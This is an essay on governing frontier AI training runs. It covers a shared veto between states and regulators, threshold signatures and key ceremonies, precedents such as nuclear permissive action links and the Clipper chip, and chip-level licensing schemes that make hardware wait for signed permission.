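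A button that shuts down the whole industry is of little help when states disagree about a single training run. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible to both governments but gives no decision procedures. A consortium would make some decisions, such as which new algorithms are too dangerous to use, according to the Forethought essay. But unless the states also agree on how to settle a dispute over one data centre, each would have to either tolerate a run it doubts or threaten to shut down the industry.

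Other critics see the whole arrangement as a surveillance state. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that its authors mean well but says the controls violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments and are "a recipe for authoritarianism". Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objects that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research is permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the deal creates a central planner.

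Alexander replies that the rules resemble those for drugs such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections without anyone calling this a dystopia. The rules would cover specialised chips that cost around $40,000 each, not phones and laptops, and he guesses they would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He concedes that a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a real loss of freedom.

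The comparison is persuasive about ordinary people's privacy, because the inspectors would visit a small number of large companies. It is much weaker on the power to order a halt, because no foreign government can stop every American pharmacy from dispensing Xanax. Naam's fear of concentrated power applies to the few officials who would hold the switches, and registering chips would not restrain them. A president also could not simply hand a switch to Beijing. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that the courts would hear the property claims.

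China has its own reasons to distrust such a switch, since the advanced chips its companies import are American designs. Fudan University has drawn attention to the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to verify their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. By the autumn the regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Trade bargaining and support for domestic chip makers may partly explain that instruction. Still, a government that suspects a hidden American switch will want to inspect the circuits of any official one, and will expect an equivalent switch over American chips.

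In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, scholars from both countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examine how the two states could turn shared goals into specific claims that each can check. They distinguish verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. Checking claims is much less demanding for a state than accepting a veto, because each government shows the other what it has done but doesn't need permission to do it. Even this may be ambitious for official talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cautions against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

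### The voluntary steps of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on frontier AI, which Mowshowitz reprints in full. Each company commits to internal controls over its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

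The accord gives no outsider a veto. The auditor assesses whether the controls are working, but no clause allows it to delay or stop a run, and the power to act stays with the company's board. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mowshowitz expects the companies to follow it because its terms are so basic, but notes that OpenAI already had such a committee before the Hugging Face attack, and that it was either left out or failed to act. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If that happened, an auditor who already knew the company's systems could become a key holder fairly quickly.

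The US government has exercised something like a veto over releases without the legal power to do so. Alexander recounts that it temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the government has no specific authority to block a deployment and no concrete thresholds for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored a White House request. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calls this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Developers can therefore be refused without having had a published standard to meet, and the government cannot be sure that the next developer will comply.

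OpenAI's call that autumn for safety cases before frontier training comes closer to authorisation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one before training would let reviewers assess the argument while they could still prevent the run. Whether this amounts to a veto depends on who must accept the case. A regulator would hold a key if the chips could not start until it accepted the case, but the developer would hold all the keys if its own board's acceptance were enough.

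## Splitting the signing power and guarding the shares

Once the parties have settled who must consent to a run, they need a signing key that none of them can use alone. Cutting the key into pieces is the obvious method, but it weakens the key because each holder has far less left to guess. Suppose the developer keeps the first 128 bits of a 256-bit key and the regulator keeps the last 128. With the elliptic-curve signatures in common use, the best known way to recover a whole key takes about 2^128 steps, which is beyond anyone's reach. Someone who already holds half the key needs only about 2^64 steps, which a well-funded state could manage. Adding holders makes the problem worse. If four people hold 64 bits each, any three of them can find the missing piece in less than a day on a laptop.

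A better split gives each holder a share that is as long as the key but reveals nothing about it. The developer receives a random string of bits. The regulator receives the XOR of that string and the key, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the key is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the regulator's share is 1101, and XORing the two shares gives 1011 again. The regulator learns nothing about the key from 1101, because each possible key would produce that share with exactly one random string, and all the strings were equally likely.

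The same method works for any number of holders, but it requires every share. If a fire destroys the regulator's share, the key is lost, and every chip that accepts only that key can no longer be used for large runs.

### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a secret so that it can be recovered even when some holders are absent. It begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

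Shamir's solution relies on a fact from school geometry: two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose any k of n holders should be able to recover a secret number s. A dealer picks a prime number p larger than both s and n, chooses k − 1 random coefficients, and forms

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p),

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Holder number i receives f(i). The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody. Any k holders can recover it by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results:

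s = sum of λᵢ × f(i), where λᵢ is the product of j / (j − i) over the other holders j taking part.

With p = 97, a secret of 42 and the line f(x) = 42 + 17x, any two of three holders can recover the secret. The shares are f(1) = 59 for the developer, f(2) = 76 for the regulator and f(3) = 93 for the auditor. When the developer and the regulator combine their shares, the weights are 2/(2 − 1) = 2 and 1/(1 − 2) = −1, which gives 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. The regulator and the auditor get 3 × 76 − 2 × 93 = 42, and the developer and the auditor get (3 × 59 − 93)/2 = 42.

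The developer learns nothing about the secret from its share of 59 alone. If the secret were 10, the slope of the line would have to be 49, and if it were 90, the slope would have to be 66, since 90 + 66 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all the secrets remain equally likely. Without remainders, a share of 59 and a positive slope would rule out every secret of 59 or more. Faster computers don't help the developer, because no calculation could single out the right secret.

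Shamir also pointed out that the dealer can give an important holder more than one share. This suits the rule that the regulator must sign together with either the developer or the auditor. With a threshold of three, the regulator holds two shares and the others hold one each. The developer and the auditor then have only two shares between them and can't act without the regulator.

### Signing without assembling the key

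Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert magnetic cards into a machine, which builds a temporary copy of the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. The machine holds nothing secret between uses, but it holds the entire key while signing, so anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy and sign alone from then on. Two rival states would therefore find it hard to agree on who should build the machine.

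A threshold signature removes the need for the machine. FROST is one well-documented scheme. *FROST* (Komlo and Goldberg, 2020) proves it secure as long as an attacker controls fewer holders than the threshold and the discrete logarithm, a standard mathematical problem, stays hard to solve. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the signing steps in enough detail for programmers to follow.

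FROST produces Schnorr signatures. In an ordinary Schnorr signature, the private key is a number s and the public key is PK = sB, where B is a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying B by s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from PK. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = rB. The signer then hashes R, PK and the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes z = r + cs. The signature is the pair (R, z), and anyone can check it by confirming that zB = R + cPK. Because z is a sum, several people can each compute part of it.

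First, the holders have to create a key that none of them ever sees. The docs.rs documentation for *frost-core 3.0.0*, a FROST software library, describes a method in which every holder acts as a dealer at the same time and adds up the shares it receives. In the toy example, the developer, the regulator and the auditor each choose a secret line and send the other two their points on it.

| Secret line | Developer's point | Regulator's point | Auditor's point |
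|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: 12 + 5x | 17 | 22 | 27 |
| Regulator: 20 + 9x | 29 | 38 | 47 |
| Auditor: 10 + 3x | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Total: each holder's share | 59 | 76 | 93 |

The three lines add up to 42 + 17x, so the shares are the same as before, but this time nobody chose 42 and nobody knows it. The holders publish 12B, 20B and 10B, which add up to the public key, 42B.

They also publish B multiplied by each slope, so each holder can check the points it receives. The regulator can confirm that the developer's 22 is correct by checking that 22B = 12B + 2 × 5B. All the holders must see the same published values, and each must prove that it knows its own secret number. Without that proof, the last holder to publish could choose a value that cancels the others' contributions and gives it sole control of the key.

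Signing takes two rounds. In the first, each holder taking part generates two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and publishes dᵢB and eᵢB. In the second, a coordinator sends each of them the document to be signed and everyone's published values. Each holder checks the document, computes the challenge c, and returns a partial signature:

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + λᵢsᵢc

Here sᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ is its weight from Shamir's formula. The binding factor ρᵢ comes from hashing the document together with everyone's published values. It ties the partial signature to one document and one signing session, so an attacker can't combine pieces from several sessions into a forgery. The coordinator then sums the partial signatures.

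Suppose the developer and the regulator sign with nonce terms of 30 and 11, and the challenge is 5. The developer returns 30 + 2 × 59 × 5 = 620, or 38 modulo 97. The regulator returns 11 − 76 × 5 = −369, or 19 modulo 97. The total is 57. Someone who held the whole key and used a nonce of 41 would get 41 + 5 × 42 = 251, which is also 57 modulo 97.

A chip can therefore check the result as an ordinary signature under one public key. One version of FROST produces Ed25519 signatures, which much software can already check. That version uses a prime slightly above 2^252 in place of 97.

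The coordinator learns no secrets, so even a corrupt one can only block a signature. Any participant can also block one, because FROST produces no signature unless everyone who started the session finishes it correctly. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad partial signature by testing each one, but it can't tell a holder that refuses to sign from one whose network is down.

Nonces are the most delicate part in practice. Connolly and colleagues require each holder to delete them after one use, because reusing them can let other participants recover the key. An administrator who restores a signing server from a backup could also restore used nonces, which the server could then reuse.

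### One shared key or several separate ones

The alternative is a joint signature, in which each party signs with its own complete key. This is less elegant but usually better when two parties must both consent.

If something goes wrong, a court will want to know who approved the run. A joint signature records this in the approval itself, so the court can check it years later. With a threshold signature under a two-of-three rule, the regulator can claim that the developer and the auditor signed without it, and the signature can't show whether that is true. The holders could keep signed logs of each session, but those logs would amount to a joint signature. Requiring every holder to take part solves the problem, because a valid signature then shows that they all did.

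Threshold signatures are better at hiding who signed, which could protect an auditor from retaliation by a developer or stop rivals from learning which government hesitated. Still, a public body that authorises something dangerous should usually have to disclose that it did.

The main advantage of a shared key is that its holders are easier to replace. The 20,000 chips in the example run contain one public key, and the holders can redistribute shares of the signing key without updating any chip. With joint signatures, the chips need a new list of keys whenever a holder changes, and an attacker who could forge that update would control all authorisation. But it is also easier to change the holders of a shared key in secret. Under a two-of-three rule, the developer and the auditor have enough shares to set up a new group without the regulator, and the chips would still accept the new group's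 signatures.

The two methods also work well together. The developer and the regulator can have separate keys, while the regulator divides its key among several offices with a threshold scheme. The chips would record that the regulator approved, and no single official could approve on its behalf. The regulator could move an office or replace an official without updating the chips.

### Standards in 2026

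Joint signatures can use existing signature standards, but threshold schemes have no comparable standard yet. Connolly and colleagues describe their FROST specification as informational and say it is not a standard. It doesn't specify joint key generation, and its appendix covers only key generation by a trusted dealer. A draft protocol for Bitcoin, *bip frost dkg*, warns that a compromised dealer could forge signatures at will.

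NIST, the American standards institute, issued its first call for threshold schemes in January 2026. It asked teams to present previews before submitting full specifications, open-source code and test results. Three rounds of previews produced 60 entries, including FROST, with the last talks scheduled for 13 October. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after those talks. Public analysis of the submissions comes next, followed by a report that may recommend further steps, according to Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*. A finished standard is therefore probably years away, and NIST's notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been a draft since 2022.

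The delay matters more for chips than for most software because a public key built into a chip can be hard to replace. A large enough quantum computer would break FROST, as it would every Schnorr scheme. Three of the NIST previews, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, offer threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum attack. Two of those three teams disclosed patents or pending patents that might apply, which could complicate using their schemes in a treaty.

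The track record of threshold signing in cryptocurrency is only a partial guide, because the owner of the coins wants the signature to be correct, while a developer seeking approval for a run may want an incorrect one.

### Keeping, replacing and losing shares

A split key is only as safe as the places where its holders keep their shares. The usual place is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that generates a key, signs with it and never releases it in readable form. Many of these modules erase their contents if someone tries to open the case.

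The module prevents copying, but it doesn't check whether a document is harmful before signing it. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to sign. The thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, so they approved a transfer they never saw. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, because a threshold scheme will otherwise sign anything it receives. For a training run, each holder should read the declaration on its own computer, using software that the other parties didn't supply, and compute the hash there before signing.

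Modules break, so holders need backups, and every backup is another copy that could be stolen. A regulator could use Shamir's scheme to divide the backup of its key among five officials, so that any three can restore it. If each official independently has a 5% chance of losing a share, the chance that the backup fails is about 0.1%. Restoring the backup means reassembling the key, which is tolerable because it happens rarely, inside a new module and in front of witnesses.

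Holders of a shared key can also replace their shares without changing the key. In the toy example, they jointly generate a random line that passes through zero, such as 43x, and add its points to their shares. The line becomes 42 + 60x and the shares become 5, 65 and 28. A thief who stole the developer's old 59 and later steals the regulator's new 65 would compute 2 × 59 − 65 = 53 instead of the key, 42. As Shamir observed, frequent changes stop an attacker from collecting shares one at a time.

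This protection depends on the holders deleting their old shares. Suppose the auditor resigns, keeps a copy of 93, and sells it to a developer that has kept its own 59. Those two old shares still give 42, no matter how often the others have refreshed their shares since. If a holder leaves and the parties don't trust the developer to have deleted its old share, they have to create a new key and update the chips.

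If a holder under a two-of-three rule dies or goes bankrupt, the remaining two can issue a share to a successor. That share could be a fourth point on the original line: 42 + 4 × 17 = 110, or 13 modulo 97. If there are two holders and both must sign, losing either key for good locks the chips permanently unless the parties have planned for it. Each could register a reserve key in advance and store it at another site. The reserve key is as powerful as the original, so it needs equally good protection, even though its owner will almost never use it. The parties should assume that a lost share has been stolen until they can show otherwise.

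### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The best-tested public example of such precautions protects the Domain Name System, which translates names like example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010, signatures have let computers check that the addresses they receive are genuine. The chain of signatures starts with one root key, so anyone who stole that key could begin to forge the rest.

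Two organisations divide the work. Verisign, an American company, uses an everyday key to sign the list at the top of the system. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA, keeps the root key and uses it only to sign Verisign's everyday keys. It signs them at a ceremony every three months, alternating between sites in Virginia and California. Slides by Ondřej Filip show a secure room containing a second room, which holds safes, one of them with deposit boxes inside. IANA records the whole ceremony on video.

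At least nine people have to attend the ceremony, according to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony*. An administrator carries out the steps of a written script. A witness makes sure the administrator follows it and, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, records every deviation. Both have deputies, partly because nobody may be alone in either room. Two more people open the safes. The remaining three are crypto officers, volunteers from the technical community who each bring the physical key to a deposit box. The boxes contain the credentials that switch on the hardware security module. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, the officers are also expected to tell the wider community whether the ceremony was conducted properly.

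Each site has seven crypto officers, and any three can activate the key. Recovering the backup takes five of seven other volunteers, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. If each volunteer is free 80% of the time, at least three of seven will be available for 99.5% of ceremonies, but at least five for only 85%. The higher threshold for recovery is sensible because recovery is rarer and more dangerous and can wait longer.

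In February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had jammed. IANA postponed the ceremony, a locksmith drilled the safe open, and the participants met a few days late. Two months later the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home. Some of them mailed their deposit-box keys to IANA in tamper-evident bags and watched online while a small staff used the keys. That ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three, in case nobody could travel to the next one either.

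Internet users noticed nothing on either occasion, because each ceremony prepares signatures for a quarter that starts about seven weeks later. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that those signatures cover nine slots of about ten days, with validity periods that overlap by at least five days. A regulator could likewise sign several short licences in one session, but it would have to release them one at a time, because a developer already holding 20 weekly licences could ignore any later objection.

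The comparison with training runs has limits. The crypto officers check that a routine task follows its script, not whether it should be done at all. It takes three of them to switch the module on, but the module holds the complete root key. The scheme protects against a dishonest employee or a burglar, but not against a flaw built in by the module's manufacturer, which is what rival states would worry about first.

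### Nuclear locks and the Clipper chip

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites permissive action links, the coded locks inside nuclear weapons, as a precedent for a shared start switch. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, many of them meant for allied aircraft and missiles. The ally had the means of delivery on its own soil, but the United States controlled the code. A developer that has the chips in its own building but needs someone else's key to use them is in much the same position.

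The people who operate a lock may see it as an obstacle to their job. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that the Air Force had set the code on a related launch lock to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. Either way, an inspector who checked only that the lock was fitted would have learned nothing about the code. A developer behind schedule would have a similar motive to make its own lock easy to open.

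Permissive action links also give little guidance on what to do when the parties disagree. The people who hold the codes belong to one chain of command, and the president can order them to act. Nobody can give such an order to both a developer and a regulator, let alone to both the US and Chinese governments.

The Clipper chip is the closest precedent for dividing a key between government offices, and it went badly. In April 1993 the White House proposed that telephones use a chip designed by the National Security Agency, which would encrypt calls but let police with legal authority listen. Every chip had an 80-bit key, and the government would keep a copy split between NIST and the Treasury.

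The split was cryptographically sound. Each part was as long as the key, and recovering the key required XORing the two. If the designers had cut the key in half, each agency would have had only 40 bits left to guess, or about a trillion possibilities. But the police had to reassemble the key to use it, so after the first warrant their equipment could decrypt all of that chip's calls. The public had to trust the police to delete the key when the warrant expired.

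The choice of agencies was a worse problem. NIST and the Treasury both belonged to the executive branch, so critics had little reason to think that one would refuse a request the other had granted. Two offices that answer to the same president are closer to one key holder than to two, however the key is split. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also published a weakness in the check meant to keep the chip's calls readable to the authorities. Few people bought the phones, and by 1996 the scheme was effectively over.

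### A checklist for an auditor of the keys

An auditor can test most of these arrangements without seeing any secret. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) covers the actions before and after a ceremony as well as the ceremony itself, and an auditor of training approvals should examine all three stages.

- Find out who generated the keys and whether anyone, including a dealer or a supplier, ever had a complete one. Watch the recording as well as reading the minutes.
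- Take the public key from each holder and from a random sample of chips, and confirm that they agree.
- List everyone who could gain control of enough shares to sign, including system administrators and the people who keep the backups. If one contractor runs the modules for two holders, count those holders as one.
- Check who made each module and who updates its software.
- Choose a past approval and ask each signer to produce the exact declaration that it read. Hash it on an independent computer and compare the result with what the holders signed.
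- Submit a test declaration with one figure changed and see whether anyone notices.
- Repeat the test with a holder absent, and time how long the deputy takes to respond.
- Have each holder restore its key from backup in a drill, and make sure that the restored system contains no old nonces.
- For every holder or official who has left, look for evidence that the others replaced their shares and destroyed the old ones. If the only evidence is the developer's word, recommend a new key.
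- Read the reports of deviations from the script. Several years without a single deviation probably mean that nobody was recording them.
- Ask how the parties would replace the signature method on every chip if someone broke it, and who would have to sign that update.

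## Making the chips wait for permission

Requiring a joint signature on a declaration can't stop a developer from training without that signature, however well the parties guard their keys. The developer has the chips, electricity and code, and the chips will run whatever it loads onto them. Approval becomes a condition of training only if the hardware, or whoever operates it, won't start a training run without it.

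### The cloud provider as gatekeeper

The simplest gate is a cloud provider that checks the approval before it allocates any chips. If the developer in the example rents its 20,000 chips, it sends the provider the run declaration and the required signatures. The provider's scheduling software hashes the declaration, checks the signatures against the public keys it holds, and reserves the listed chips until the end date. If the regulator withdraws its consent in week nine, the provider can take the chips back within minutes.

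None of this needs new hardware. Ansari rates access control by providers as deployable now, because providers already suspend customers. A provider could also warn the regulator when the run has used, say, 80% of its 69 million chip-hours.

But a developer that one provider turns away can go to another country, or split the run among several providers, none of which sees the whole. A developer with its own data centre doesn't need a provider at all. The gate is also only software, so the provider's administrators can override it. The gate may be enough for a domestic regulator that can inspect the provider's logs and fine it for breaches. A rival state can do neither, so it will want the chips themselves to check that a run is authorised.

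### Offline licensing

In January 2024 the American think tank CNAS (2024) outlined a security module that would block an AI chip from running unless it had valid firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip) and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip doesn't need an internet connection, as its owner can fetch the licence and load it by hand.

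A licence in this design is a small signed file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at a realistic 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in about a week.

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is sensible, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
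2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
3. If one passes, the chip records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip locks when its permission runs out, rather than when it receives an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a stop signal.

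The design depends on three protections. The chip must verify its firmware, or the owner could install a version without the licence check. It also needs protection against rollback, because older firmware carries the maker's genuine signature but has no licence check. A counter that can only go up records the oldest version the chip will accept. Finally, the chip needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, or the owner could erase the record of used licences and load the same one again.

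According to Petrie, Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, but doesn't indicate how much secure memory is free. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are unused. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out after less than two years of weekly licences.

For chips without such memory, Petrie's fallback is to have the chip generate a fresh random number each time it starts. The chip sends the number to the regulator, which signs a licence valid only for that number. Old licences are then useless, and the chip doesn't have to keep any record between restarts. But the regulator has to sign a new licence every time a chip restarts, so its key must be available around the clock. A key on a server that signs requests automatically is also easier to steal than one in a safe.

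The parties may have overlooked that the chip maker also holds a key in the firmware design. The chip maker signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key, so anyone who controls the chip maker's key can issue a version that accepts a different regulator's licences or requires none. Petrie warns about theft of this key and about dishonest employees. Two rival states would worry more about a government ordering its own chip maker to sign such a version. To prevent this, the chip would have to require several parties' signatures on new firmware as well as on licences.

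### Licences for the example run

The example run needs 10^26 FLOP from 20,000 chips, or 5 × 10^21 from each. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 2.4 × 10^20 in a week. The developer therefore needs 21 weekly licences per chip, or 420,000 in total. The last licence for each chip should cover only two-thirds of a week, because 21 full weeks would exceed the budget by 1.6%.

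Petrie's meter counts cycles, not FLOP, because every chip can count cycles and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. A developer that raised its chips' useful speed from 40% to 50% of their peak could do 25% more training on the same licences. The parties would have to accept that margin or adjust the allowances when the developer's efficiency changed.

When two parties must approve, both have to sign each licence. If they share one key, the chip needs no change, but if each signs with its own key, the chip has to count the signers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this check for firmware updates, and it would work equally well for licences. The chip ignores signatures from anyone not on its list of key holders, counts each signer only once so that one party can't pass for two, and accepts the file when it has enough valid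 signatures. A simple count can't enforce a rule such as "the regulator plus either of the others", so the chip would need a separate check for the regulator's signature.

Two parties would have to produce 840,000 signatures for the run, which is easy for a server but impossible for officials at a ceremony. They could instead put each week's 20,000 licences into a Merkle tree and each sign only the root, once a week. Each chip would receive its own licence, the two signatures, and the 15 hashes (480 bytes) that connect the licence to the root. Before signing, each party should rebuild the tree from the full list of licences, because it can't tell from the root alone whether the tree includes licences for chips outside the run.

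A single approval at the start would cap the total compute just as well as weekly renewal. But it couldn't be one long licence per chip, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. A restart in week ten would lose half the run's allowance. The regulator would instead have to hand over all 21 weekly licences at the start and give up its power to stop the run. Releasing them weekly preserves that power and means that a stolen chip soon becomes useless.

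But if a chip-hour is worth $2, a signature that arrives a day late costs the developer nearly $1 million in idle chips. If each chip also restarts once a month and loses half a week's allowance each time, the developer will need about 48,000 replacement licences, adding 12% to the planned total. Unless the chips keep a trustworthy record, the regulator can't tell whether a restart wiped out an allowance or the developer used it up, so replacing licences generously would loosen the budget by the same 12%.

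A "weekly" licence in this design is used up only as the chip runs through cycles, so it doesn't expire after a week if the chip is idle. A developer could therefore save licences for a time when the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving signed evidence from the chips that they have used their old ones. A secure clock would solve the problem more directly, because each licence could then carry an end date.

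*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, still lists the size of each licence and joint issuing by several parties as open questions. For a run like the example, monthly licences seem a reasonable starting point, with weekly ones for stages of training that worry the regulator.

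### Three places to put the lock

A firmware lock is vulnerable to someone with physical access to the chip. Petrie concedes this but argues that physical attacks would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Hardware designs are meant to make these attacks even harder.

The cheapest option is to reuse counters that chips already have. According to Ansari, the H100 tracks its FLOP, memory use, network traffic and power, and a chip maker could add logic that compares these readings with a licensed maximum. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a chip whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed the example run would take 40 years, or the developer would need two million chips to finish on time. Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock processor features, is a commercial precedent.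 But chip makers designed the counters to find faults, not to withstand tampering by the chips' owners, and Ansari considers this the weakest of the three options against a determined opponent.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To add to the allowance, the block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. When the allowance runs out, the block halts its operation. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an 80-billion-transistor chip such as the H100.

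This design is attractive because an attacker, who normally needs to find only one weakness, has to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working logic beside them. The public key is built into the circuit, so the chip contains no secret worth extracting and its maker can't change the key later. This strengthens the case for a shared signing key, because a hard-wired list of signatories could not be changed either.

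Renewal becomes much more cumbersome. With 10,000 blocks in each of 20,000 chips, the example run would need 4.2 billion block licences over 21 weeks. Merkle trees would reduce the number of signatures, but every block would then also have to check a path of hashes. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre. Petrie puts them at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which would correspond to roughly 1,000 blocks, but 10,000 blocks with 128-bit numbers would produce 160 kilobytes. The whole cluster would then send out 3.2 gigabytes a week of data that nobody can interpret. A valuable piece of code could be smuggled out in the first week's batch, although a trillion-parameter model would take about 12 years.

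The third design, usually called FlexHEG, is the sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The processor can therefore block unlicensed work without relying on the AI chip to work as intended. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors can trigger a response that erases the keys or permanently disables the chip.

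The guarantee processor is small and separate, so its designers can publish the design for both sides to inspect. Chip makers are unlikely to allow this for an entire AI chip. The separation also eases a problem described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). If the same chip does the AI computation and enforces the rules, tightening its security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip, which conflicts with the maker's commercial interests.

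The enclosure is harder to get right. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving an opening for tools, and technicians can't easily replace a part that fails inside it. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and says it is still unclear how much routing all data through it would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that one part of this, encrypting an H100's traffic with neighbouring chips, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. They think governments could probably break the best existing enclosures, though at an unknown cost per chip. One expert quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of.

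Ansari suggests existing counters for domestic rules, where providers cooperate, and sealed enclosures for treaties. This seems sensible, but the embedded blocks deserve more attention than Ansari gives them, because they protect better against a state willing to attack its chips openly. Opening one box wouldn't be enough to defeat them.

### Counting across many chips

A licence for each chip limits what that chip does, but a rule about the size of a training run requires a total for the model. Adding up the chips' meter readings isn't enough, because the developer may use some chips for other work or pass the same intermediate result back and forth.

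Petrie and Aarne illustrate the second problem with two chips. One does 2,000 operations and sends the result to the other, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the pair had done only 3,000 operations. In their solution, each guarantee processor keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data, and attaches the list to everything it sends. A processor that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip instead of adding them. The list would take about 30 megabytes for a million chips, so it would take about 600 kilobytes for the example's 20,000.

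The count can miss work whose results a chip never sends on, including some failed attempts to produce synthetic data. A declaration that counts abandoned work toward the budget would therefore also need a meter on each chip.

A developer could also try to reset the count by saving a checkpoint and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor inspect large files before they enter the system, or holding them outside for about three months. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month wait, a developer that chained ten runs to reach 10^27 would spend more than two years waiting. The wait would also delay honest developers bringing in new data, so most would probably choose the inspection.

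### Years to build, and chips already sold

The estimates differ mainly in whether they require new silicon.

| Approach | Source | Development | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by firmware update | Petrie | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version | Within 12 months |
| FlexHEG fitted to existing machines | Petrie and Aarne | Not given separately | 2–4 years, if integration is straightforward |
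| FlexHEG built into new chips | Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 3.7–7.9 years in total |
| On-chip metering | Aarne and co-authors, cited by Ansari | 18 months to 4 years | 4 further years |

Most of these figures come from a few people who want the technology built, and none come from a chip maker that has committed to a schedule. Petrie made the one-year firmware estimate without access to the chips' internal designs. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use, but it is far from a chip that waits for two signatures.

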